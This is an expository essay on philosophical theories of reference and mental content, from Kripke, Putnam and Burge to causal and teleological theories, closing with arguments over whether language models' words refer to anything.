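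The usual reply is that people's concepts are stable enough without any fixed entry, because their habits and surroundings are stable. A person meets much the same birds this week as last week, with much the same brain, and talks about them with people who use the same words. In Dieciuc and Folstein's version of this reply, long-term memory holds a slowly changing record of which features go together in the world a person has experienced, while what the person draws from it for a given task changes quickly. They describe an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the front of the temporal lobe in healthy volunteers. The volunteers then named atypical things more slowly than typical ones, which they had not done before. Such an effect is easier to explain if memory already has some lasting organisation.

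Shared habits can explain why people retrieve similar things, but not why their thoughts are about the same thing. Someone who knows both Judy and her identical twin, Trudy, could bring the same details to mind for each and still be thinking about two different women. A person who thinks of cherries as red at lunch and as round at dinner has thought about the same fruit twice. So a change in what someone retrieves is not the same as a change in what they mean, and most of the experiments measure only what people retrieve.

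| Example | Does what comes to mind change? | Does what the word covers change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cherries on someone's lips or on the floor | Yes, from colour to shape | No |
| A triangle or a figure with three sides | Yes, the drawings differ | No |
| The secretaries' beverage | Yes, towards coffee and tea | No, milk is still a beverage |
| A cup that holds mashed potato | Yes, towards food and bowls | Disputed |
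| An island in the sea or in a kitchen | Yes | Yes |

Gabora often uses the example of kitchen islands, because being surrounded by water had seemed essential to islands. They show that context can change what a word means, but "island" has plausibly just acquired a second sense, which a dictionary can list. Defenders of the dynamic view might ask how we know that other words keep their meaning. The Psychonomic Society's *#symbodiment should be #symbodimeaning* raises this question about "kick". One test is whether people would contradict each other. If I say there are no cherries in the house and you find some on the floor, I was wrong, even if I had been thinking of their colour.

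People can be wrong about what belongs even to an ad hoc category, such as "things to save from a burning house". Someone who runs out with a jewellery box and finds it empty was mistaken about what was worth saving, although the box fitted everything they had in mind when they picked it up. This counts against the view that what a person has in mind determines what a concept covers. Ad hoc categories look like the best case for that view, since nothing belongs to one until somebody has a reason to group its members.

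## Whether reference is fixed outside the head

If what people have in mind doesn't determine what their words refer to, something else must. In the 1970s three philosophers argued that part of what determines reference lies outside the speaker. They persuaded so many others that the philosopher Sarah Sawyer could write, with slight exaggeration, in the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about half favoured externalism about mental content and a fifth favoured internalism, the view that content depends only on what is inside the thinker.

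### Gödel and Schmidt

Frege thought that a name's sense determines its referent, and many later philosophers took the sense to be a description. On that view, "Gödel" refers to whoever fits the description the speaker associates with the name. Saul Kripke attacked this view in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*.

The only thing many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had really done the work, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and taken the credit. If the name "Gödel" referred to whoever fits the description these people have in mind, they would be using it to talk about Schmidt. Kripke thinks they would obviously be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

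To take a real case, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. When they say "Peano" they don't mean Dedekind. Similarly, someone who believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still has a belief about Einstein, though a false one.

A defender of descriptions can't explain what "Gödel" refers to by saying that everyone uses it to mean "the man who most people think proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", because then nobody would have attributed the proof to anyone in particular.

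Kripke proposes that a name refers through the actual chain of speakers who passed it on, whatever the current speaker believes about that chain. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who pass the name on. Someone who later hears of the physicist Richard Feynman through such a chain can refer to him even if they can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, and don't remember where they heard the name.

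Kripke admits that a causal chain isn't enough to fix reference. If he names his pet aardvark "Napoleon", a chain runs from his use of the name to the French emperor, but he is talking about the aardvark. So each person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. The chain for "Santa Claus" may lead back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably don't refer to him. Reference therefore depends partly on speakers' intentions, and since these are intentions about reference, Kripke hasn't explained reference in other terms. He says he is offering a better picture, not a theory. His argument shows that later speakers can use a name without a correct description, but he allows that a description can determine reference at the start of a chain, as when astronomers named Neptune.

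### Water, elms and Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of thing. He attacked two assumptions that philosophers had long held together:

- Knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, one that involves nothing outside the person.
- A word's meaning determines its extension.

If both are true, two people in the same psychological state must use a word with the same extension. Putnam tried to describe two people in the same psychological state who use a word with different extensions.

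Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps isn't H₂O. The liquid has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ, but it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 an Englishman called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth both say "water", with the same feelings and the same beliefs about the stuff they drink. Neither knows any chemistry. Putnam concludes that Oscar's word nevertheless refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ.

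Putnam's claim that Oscar's word already excluded XYZ in 1750 isn't obvious. He argues that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass and most of the other stuff people call water. It may take chemists decades to find out whether another sample is the same liquid. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called its lakes water, he would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. The hidden structure of the samples around him anchors his word, much as most people think hidden facts about a dog keep it a dog after a surgeon has disguised it.

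A common objection is that Oscar's body is largely water, so he couldn't have an exact double on a planet without any, but a different example avoids this problem. Davidson, who agrees with Putnam's conclusion, mentions the more serious reply that "water" might cover anything enough like water to drink, swim in and sail on. Something similar happened with "jade". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people once couldn't distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite and called both jade. Chemists eventually learned to tell them apart, but the word still covers both. So whether hidden structure determines a word's reference seems to depend on how speakers use the word, which depends partly on what is in their heads.

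In Putnam's other example, he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each simply as a common tree that loses its leaves. Yet when he said "elm" he referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people can recognise them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. People can wear or sell gold rings without knowing how to test for gold, because they can rely on the few who do. Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", since if the words "elm" and "beech" were swapped on Twin Earth, his double would say "elm" with the same vague idea in mind and refer to beeches.

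An internalist can answer that Putnam did have different ideas of the two trees, since he thought of an elm as what experts call "elm". But his double has the same idea, and it refers to beeches because the double's experts call beeches "elms". The description depends on experts to determine which tree it refers to. The experts can't all defer to one another, for the same reason that a reader can't learn a first language from a dictionary, so somebody must be connected to elms in another way.

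### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples concern what words refer to. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the social environment also affects what people think.

He begins with a man who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man tells his doctor he fears that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it can't be in his thigh. The man accepts this and asks what might be wrong with his leg.

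Burge then imagines the same man with the same body, sensations and history of hearing and saying the word, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various rheumatic ailments outside the joints as well. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word for it. Burge concludes that the man doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh, but has a different belief, which could well be true. The two men are the same on the inside, so the difference in their beliefs must come from the way other people use the word.

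The anchor here is a community's usage, which doesn't require any hidden structure. Burge thought the argument would work even for "sofa" and "contract". Burge's conclusion also differs slightly from Putnam's slogan. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, Burge holds that meanings are in the head but external reality partly determines which meanings they are. Davidson compares mental states to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

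Burge's argument depends on taking the patient at his word when he says he has arthritis in his thigh, which Davidson thinks we shouldn't do. Davidson once believed that only inflammation caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis. Suppose he and his friend Arthur, who knows better, both say that Carl has arthritis. Burge would say they share a belief. But somebody passing on both opinions to a doctor ought to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must involve calcium, and Davidson takes this as a sign that the two beliefs were different.

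Burge can reply that the report is true without the addition but might mislead the doctor. His account of reference seems better, because when the doctor corrects the patient, the patient accepts that he was wrong about arthritis. He doesn't say that he was using the word for some other ailment. But Davidson has a point about reasoning, since he and Arthur would draw different conclusions from learning that Carl has gout.

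Davidson also worries that if facts unknown to us help determine what we think, we may not know our own thoughts. Burge later answered that a person who thinks "I believe water is wet" uses the same concept of water in that thought as in the belief it is about. Whatever determines the content of the belief also determines the content of the thought about it, so the person can't be wrong in this way about what they believe.

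### Cows on dark nights

Kripke, Putnam and Burge assume that somebody can already think about elms or name a baby. Causal theorists want to explain this ability without assuming any meanings. Their explanation would also fill a gap in the symbolists' reply to Harnad. Symbolists reply that symbols mean something once they have the right connection to the world, and causal theorists would explain what that connection is.

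Suppose horses cause H, a type of brain event, and cows also cause it on dark nights. If H is about whatever causes it, then H means "horse or cow" and can never be mistaken. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Harnad's horse detector also had it. A horse also causes H by way of a pattern of light on the retina, so a causal theory must explain why H is about the horse and not the pattern.

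An obvious remedy is to count only what causes H in good conditions. This excludes the cows but not the retinal patterns, which also occur in daylight. Fodor also asked why H should still mean "horse" after dark, since one could just as well say that it means "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night.

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that the thought "horse" gets its meaning during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that only horses trigger it. On this view, if anything else triggers the thought afterwards, the learner has made an error. Fodor objected that learning has no definite end. Also, a cow on a dark night would have triggered the thought during the lessons if the learner had met one, so the learner could equally be said to have learned to recognise horses and dimly lit cows. The teacher didn't intend that, but appealing to the teacher's intentions would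 explain the meaning of one person's thought by the meaning of another's.

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, since a broken fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an example that troubled him. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the oxygen-free mud they need to survive. A bar magnet can draw them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria have made a mistake if their magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen, but not if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

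Dretske answered that genuine representation requires the ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. A person can find out that a horse is nearby from its shape, its whinny, a hoofprint or a note on the stable door, and can keep learning new signals, so there is no fixed list of signals that H could be about instead of horses. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer works, and it seems to imply that innate perceptions represent nothing.

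Fodor's own theory needs neither teachers nor functions. On his asymmetric dependence theory, H means "horse" if:

- it is a law that horses cause H;
- anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, but horses don't cause H only because the other thing does;
- this dependence holds at the present time, not just in the history of how the connections arose.

We can apply the theory by imagining that one connection breaks at a time. If horses no longer caused H, cows wouldn't cause it either, because they do so only when we mistake them for horses. If better street lighting stopped cows from causing H, horses would still cause it. So H means "horse". The last condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had earlier salivated at food. Salivation doesn't mean food, and once the dogs have learned the response, the bell might make them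 salivate even if food no longer did.

The theory has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. When people couldn't distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from triggering a thought would have stopped the other too, so neither depended on the other in the one-way manner Fodor required. Electrodes in the brain could also trigger H whether or not horses did. The hardest objection is that cows' ability to trigger H seems to depend on horses' ability to do so only because H already means "horse". Fodor could reply that his theory needs this dependence to exist but doesn't have to explain it, but the theory was supposed to explain meaning.

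Ruth Millikan looks at how an organism uses a signal. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there really was danger, which is why beavers still respond to the splash. So the splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms, whereas Dretske originally required a signal to be perfectly reliable in the right conditions.

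Natural selection didn't give people a separate brain state for every concept, but Millikan allows learning to play a similar role. Suppose a child learns to use H in feeding and riding horses. These activities succeeded, and the child kept using H for them, because horses were present. Cows that occasionally triggered H contributed nothing to this success, so they aren't part of what H means.

It is often unclear, though, exactly what was selected. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Millikan holds that the frog's signal means "frog food", because snapping succeeds only if it catches food. Karen Neander, who has a related theory, holds that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eyes can't respond to nutritional value. If the frog snaps at a rolling lead pellet, it makes a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander.

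Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that Millikan's kind of answer can be implausible. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the state they enjoy represents a place without predators, although they have never thought about predators. According to the encyclopedia, no causal theory is generally accepted as a way of separating the causes that determine meaning from the rest.

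### The man from the swamp

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman wouldn't mean anything by the noises he made, because he hadn't learned any of the words. Swampman would need time to acquire a history of dealing with the world.

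Millikan's theory implies the same thing, since nothing in Swampman has been through selection or learning. Many people find this unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this implication as their main reason for rejecting theories based on biological functions.

Millikan and Neander reply that this reaction may be wrong. Water without H₂O would have seemed possible in 1700, but it wasn't, and thought without a history may be impossible too. David Papineau replies that his theory concerns what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no swampmen. His reply is less convincing, because if a swampman could think without a history, thinking can't essentially consist in having one.

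The Swampman example seems to require different verdicts for different words. Swampman has never met Davidson's friends, so it is reasonable to say that he can't remember them and doesn't refer to them when he uses their names. It is much harder to believe that he can look straight at a cup and reach for it without representing it. Kripke's chains fit the verdict about names, and Fodor's theory fits the verdict about the cup because it depends on what would cause Swampman's thoughts now.

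### Meaning as a role in thought

Conceptual-role theorists start from the connections between thoughts. The clearest example is "and". Anyone who understands it will infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" together with "it is wet". These inferences seem to be all there is to its meaning, and nobody has to encounter an "and" in the world to understand it. Numbers are another good example, since they have a precise role in calculation but don't cause anything.

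The theory can also explain why "the morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning. Reference alone can't explain this, because both phrases refer to Venus. Conceptual roles also help psychologists predict what people will do. When Oscar and his double are thirsty, each reaches for a glass of what he calls water. The same events in their brains move their arms in the same way, whatever the glasses contain. Fodor therefore argued in 1980 that psychologists should explain behaviour by what is inside the head, although he thought reference depends on the world.

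Twin Earth remains a problem if these roles are meant to determine reference, because Oscar and his double share them. In 1986 Ned Block left reference to an external relation, an answer also open to theory theorists. Gilbert Harman instead extended the role outside the head to include the things people perceive and act on. Both proposals include an external anchor. A theorist who wants to do without one must deny either that the twins' words refer to different things or that a theory of meaning needs reference.

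### London, tea and phlogiston

In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), Noam Chomsky points out that we can call London unhappy, ugly and polluted, and suggest destroying it and rebuilding it a hundred miles away. The word seems to stand for people, buildings, air, a place and an institution, sometimes within one sentence. No object that a physicist could pick out is unhappy, polluted and able to survive being rebuilt elsewhere. Chomsky concludes that people refer to things by using words in particular circumstances, and that linguists shouldn't look for a relation of reference between the words themselves and objects.

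He makes a related point about water. Dipping a tea bag into a cup of tap water makes tea. But if the water company filters the supply through tea leaves and exactly the same liquid comes out of the tap, it is water, though perhaps contaminated. In *Water Is Not H₂O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt similarly found that people believed tea contained a larger share of H₂O than swamp water, but called only the swamp water "water". Whether people call a liquid water evidently depends on its source and use as well as its chemistry.

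This evidence weakens Putnam's account of "water" more than it weakens externalism in general. Whether a liquid came from a tap or a teapot is also a fact outside the head. An externalist can answer Chomsky's London example by denying that a word has to refer to an object of physics. Debts and nations aren't objects of physics, but people can still be wrong about how much they owe. A letter to London, England, and a letter to London, Ontario, are about different cities even if both writers have the same vague idea of a large English-speaking place, and the history of each writer's use of the name explains the difference. Chomsky's example does show that this history alone doesn't determine whether a remark about London concerns its air or its people.

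Empty terms are harder to explain. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so it can't have caused anyone to think about it. Yet chemists understood the word, argued about the substance's supposed properties and eventually discovered that the word referred to nothing. As with "unicorn", the word's meaning can't just be its referent. Its meaning is much more likely to be its role in a theory of burning, or a description such as "whatever leaves a thing when it burns", which Kripke could accept as a way of introducing a term.

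Chemists who believed in phlogiston sometimes did have causal contact with something real. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected oxygen, which he called "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air without phlogiston. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that Priestley's term referred to oxygen when he described breathing this gas, but to nothing when he used it simply to mean air without phlogiston. If Kitcher is right, neither the causal chain nor the description determines the referent every time.

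Pointing has a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the qua problem. Someone who points at a glass of water and says "water" is pointing at a liquid, a drink and a glassful all at once. Putnam assumed the context would make clear that the word was for a kind of liquid. That seems right, but a learner must then be able to think of liquids as a kind before learning the word. So even when reference is fixed by pointing at something in the world, it depends partly on what is in the learner's head.

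### Gödel in Hong Kong

Much of this argument rests on what philosophers find obvious about imaginary cases. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave 31 American students and 41 Chinese students in Hong Kong stories in English modelled on Kripke's. In one story, a student called John has heard only that Gödel proved an important theorem, which Schmidt in fact proved. Participants chose whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the person who got the manuscript and claimed the credit.

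In two stories of this type, the Americans gave Kripke's answer about 57% of the time and the Chinese students about 32%. In two other stories, based on Kripke's remark that the prophet Jonah might be real even if everything people believe about him is false, the groups didn't differ significantly. The large share of Americans who disagreed with Kripke is at least as striking as the gap between the groups, which received most of the attention.

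Genoveva Martí objected that the experimenters had asked people for a theory of how "Gödel" refers when John uses it, when they should have observed how people use names. Machery and two colleagues responded by asking people whether one of John's statements about Gödel was true, and got similar results. Max Deutsch pointed out that "talking about" is ambiguous. Kripke himself notes that if you see Jones in the distance, mistake him for Smith and say that Smith is raking the leaves, there is a sense in which you are referring to Jones, although "Smith" is still Smith's name. Participants who said that John was talking about Schmidt might have meant only that John had the theorem's discoverer in mind. Barry Lam tested Cantonese speakers in Cantonese with differently worded stories, and reported in 2010 that they mostly agreed with Kripke.

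The experiment is therefore weak evidence that names work differently in China, but better evidence that philosophers shouldn't treat the Schmidt story as decisive. Real cases are safer to rely on. When historians found that Dedekind had discovered the axioms first, they corrected what people believed about Peano, and nobody proposed that "Peano" had referred to Dedekind all along.

### Shuffling Socrates, Plato and Aristotle

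Putnam later gave an argument against purely internal accounts of reference that does not rely on judgements about odd cases. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he showed that someone can reassign the referents of all the words in a language without changing the truth value of any sentence.

Suppose a language has the names "Socrates", "Plato" and "Aristotle" and the verb "taught". Socrates taught Plato and Plato taught Aristotle, so the extension of "taught" consists of two ordered pairs. We can reassign the names so that "Socrates" refers to Plato, "Plato" to Aristotle and "Aristotle" to Socrates, and change the extension of "taught" to match.

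| Word | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | Socrates | Plato |
| "Plato" | Plato | Aristotle |
| "Aristotle" | Aristotle | Socrates |
| "taught" | Socrates–Plato, Plato–Aristotle | Plato–Aristotle, Aristotle–Socrates |

On the shuffled interpretation, "Socrates taught Plato" is about Plato and Aristotle. That pair is in the new extension, so the sentence is still true. "Aristotle taught Socrates" is now about Socrates and Plato, and since that pair isn't in the new extension, the sentence is still false. In general, if π is the shuffle, a name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and

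"taught" now applies to π(x) and π(y) if and only if it used to apply to x and y.

Every simple sentence keeps its truth value, as does every sentence built from simple ones with words such as "not", "and" and "everyone". Every valid inference stays valid. Three objects allow six interpretations, counting the usual one, and ten objects allow more than three and a half million. Adding sentences, whether from a person or a language model, doesn't reduce the number of interpretations. If reference depended only on which sentences are true and how they are connected, nothing would make "Socrates" refer to Socrates rather than Plato.

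The mathematician Max Newman had raised a closely related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Suppose all we know is that there are three things and some relation that links the first to the second and the second to the third. A spoon, a pebble and the Moon fit this description, because in mathematics any set of pairs counts as a relation, including the set spoon–pebble and pebble–Moon. Any other three things would fit too, so the description tells us only how many things there are. Russell admitted that he had overlooked this.

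Someone might try to rule out the shuffled interpretations by adding that "Socrates" refers to the person at the start of a certain causal chain. Putnam answered that this is just another sentence, and that we can reinterpret "refers" and "causal" along with everything else. His reply works against someone who thinks that believing the causal theory determines reference. But a causal theorist holds that the causes themselves determine it, whether or not anyone has a theory about them.

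David Lewis gave a different reply in the 1980s. He argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities among things. Being an electron is a natural property, while being either an electron or a teaspoon is not. For Lewis, the best interpretation of a language makes speakers' beliefs reasonable and, as far as possible, gives their words natural referents. The usual interpretation of "taught" picks out a real relation between teachers and pupils. The shuffled interpretation includes the pair Aristotle and Socrates, although Socrates died before Aristotle was born, and only the shuffle connects that pair with the other pair. Naturalness also gives Lewis an answer to Newman, since the pairs spoon–pebble and pebble–Moon don't form a natural relation.

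Putnam could ask what makes "natural" refer to natural properties, but Lewis can give the same answer as the causal theorist. The naturalness of the properties helps determine reference, whatever anyone believes about it. Part of what determines reference is therefore outside the head, even though Lewis needs no causal chain from each thing to each word.

Naturalness helps most with words such as "gold" and least with "furniture", because nothing in nature divides bookends from furniture. It also can't distinguish things that stand in the same natural relations. If all we say about Judy and Trudy is that each is the other's identical twin, we can swap the referents of their names, and the new interpretation will be just as natural and make the same sentences true. For "Judy" to refer to Judy, somebody must have met her or got the name from someone who had.

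## Whether a language model's words refer to anything: the arguments

A language model learns from text by people who have met one another, but it has never met Judy, her twin or anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether the names in that text still refer to anyone when a model uses them. The current debate began in 2020, when the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

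### The octopus on the cable

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell, two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Even if neither castaway notices, the octopus doesn't seem to mean anything by the signal for "coconut".

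The argument has four premises:

- The octopus receives only the form of language, here the telegraph signals.
- Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
- Nobody can work out that relation from form alone.
- A model that learns from text is in the same position as the octopus.

If all four are true, a model's words mean something only to the people who read them.

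Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This undermines the prediction but not the argument, because an octopus that never gave itself away might still mean nothing by its words. To refute the argument, critics have to reject one of its premises.

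### Four kinds of grounding that lead to more representations

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask Harnad's question about vectors instead of symbols. A model manipulates its vectors by arithmetic alone, so how could a vector be about anything, except to someone who interprets it? They call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and think only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four connect a representation to other representations.

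| Kind of grounding | Example in a machine | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | A model links its vector for "dog" to its vectors for photographs of dogs | What makes the photograph vectors about dogs |
| Relational | A model links "bachelor" to "unmarried" | What makes any word in the network about something |
| Communicative | A chatbot asks which Paris the user means | How either side's words came to be about a city |
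| Epistemic | MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, looks up medical facts | What makes the stored facts about bacteria |

They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with it.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026), Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student in Bucharest, replies that their account of referential grounding is only another description in words, and that no description can supply grounding. Cojocariu is right that a theory of grounding doesn't ground anything, but the theory can still be true, just as a theory of digestion can be true without digesting anything.

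Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, taken from theories of meaning based on biological functions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke does about fire because fire causes smoke. The state must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think models easily meet the condition about information. People write about fires because there are fires, so text carries information about them, and training passes this information on to the model. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others say or write, yet they can still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a model as one more link in the chain that passes such information on.

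### From human feedback to a function

The condition about functions is harder to meet. A model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give the model's internal states a further function that involves the world.

They describe a simplified case in which developers collect pairs of answers from a model that can already follow instructions. People choose the more accurate answer in each pair, and training makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Internal states that carry information about the facts help to produce the chosen answers, so training strengthens them. These states are then part of the model because they carried that information, and this gives them the function of carrying it. If one of them later leads the model to a false answer, it has misrepresented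 the world. When such a state helps to produce a sentence, the sentence is also about the world, whether or not anyone reads it.

The method in this example, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B,

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − log(p(B) ÷ p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The number β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour.

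Suppose A is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and B is the same sentence with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra". At first p and p₀ are equal, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket becomes log 4. With β at 1, σ is then 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22.

This formula doesn't measure anything about Australia. The country affects the training only because people chose the answer that gave Canberra as the capital. If they had all believed the capital was Sydney, the same procedure would have strengthened whatever made the model output Sydney. The function of the strengthened states could therefore be to carry information about capitals, or about people's beliefs about them. The frog that snaps at pellets raises the same problem, since its signal could mean food or small dark things.

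Coelho Mollo and Millière think it misguided to demand that a theory settle exactly what a state represents, so long as the theory helps explain how the system behaves. But whether a model's states track capitals or the opinions of the people giving feedback is partly an empirical question, because the two descriptions predict different behaviour when those people are wrong. If they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model whose states track capitals might still answer "Canberra", while one whose states track their opinions would answer "Sydney".

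The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that a fairly marginal stage of training can't determine whether a model's words mean anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and meaning are separate, since simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system could produce impressive output that means nothing.

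### Is the standard the model's own?

Cojocariu argues that theories based on functions became credible because of animals such as frogs. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so its contact with the world corrects it directly. A language model that names the wrong capital only loses the approval of a person who reads its answer. That person has dealt with the world, but the model receives only a judgement about a text, so its connection to the world depends on theirs.

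A schoolchild learns the capital of Australia in much the same way, from a teacher's corrections rather than from contact with Australia, yet the child's word "Canberra" refers to Canberra. Cojocariu could reply that the child had already dealt with places and people before starting school, while the model had no such experience. That is a serious reply, but it amounts to Harnad's claim that some words must begin in direct experience. It doesn't show that feedback on text can never give a state a function.

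Cojocariu also distinguishes having causes in the world from responding to changes in it. The frog's signal stops when the fly disappears, but a model's states stay the same when the world changes. If settlers took a language model to Mars, their use of "outside" would soon change, because outside would now be a lethal vacuum, but the model would still recommend going outside for fresh air.

The model's advice would be dangerous because it would be about Mars and false. Someone who believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb is badly informed too, but still refers to Einstein. People can also refer to Napoleon, who can no longer cause a response in anyone, so reference does not always require a present response to the referent.

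The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. Commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, a reader called Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple automatic controllers so that they guide successful behaviour. If that is enough, an oven's controller represents temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't think representing something requires understanding it. Cells in the visual cortex, they say, represent edges without understanding them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether they can set understanding aside and still explain what generative AI achieves. They can set it aside if the question is only whether a state is about something, but then their conclusion is much weaker than the claim that models understand what they write.

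### Learning a board from a list of moves

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes create such functions without any human feedback. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. A model that tracks where a key is can predict the next word in thousands of differently worded stories about the key, which takes less capacity than memorising them.

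Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. But researchers found directions in its internal activations that corresponded to whether a square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they changed a square's state in the activations from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

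This is good evidence that the model uses information about the board. But Othello has fixed rules and few squares, and the moves almost completely determine the position. Text about marriage or the weather is much less orderly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to some domains.

Suppose someone fills an untrained model with random numbers that happen to match a trained model's exactly. The two models would give the same answers, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, only the trained model's states would be about anything. They accept this strange consequence, as Millikan does for Swampman, and add that even brief training would start to give the untrained model's states functions. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has reason to reject the premise that meaning requires a history of selection.

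### Meaning without reference

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role among other concepts, and that a model can learn such roles from text. They deny that meaning has to be a relation to something outside language. Many words fit their view well. People understand "unicorn" although it has no referent, and what they know about justice is largely how it relates to law, fairness and punishment.

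If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a text-only model's words can have meaning even if none of them refers to anything. How closely their meanings match what people mean would be a matter of degree, which researchers could study by comparing the relations among the model's concepts with the relations among concepts in people's minds.

We should reject the premise that roles supply all the meaning that matters. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and that something outside a network has to determine which one suits our world. Putnam makes the same point by shuffling "Socrates", "Plato" and "Aristotle". Piantadosi and Hill's account is therefore more convincing about what a model can infer than about what makes its statements true.

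### Words that arrive with a history

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen instead reject the premise that a model receives only form. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they argued in 2024 that the strings in a model's training text have histories of use, and that a community's past use of a word connects it to its referent. In a textbook, "Peano" already refers to Peano, and a person who learns the name there can refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him. A model's ignorance or lack of senses therefore shouldn't prevent it from referring to him either. In 2025, Koch applied Kripke's chains to models in more detail, for proper names and some general terms.

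If this is right, a model's words can refer without human feedback or a camera. The octopus's signal for "coconut" might refer to coconuts too, since the octopus got the signal from people who used it for coconuts.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that a model that receives a word with a history also uses it with that history. A program that picked names and verbs at random from an encyclopedia could print "Peano swam the Danube". The name would have the right history, but it is doubtful that the program would have said anything about Peano. Kripke's chains also depend on each speaker intending to use the word as earlier speakers did, and a critic can say that models have no intentions and so break the chain.

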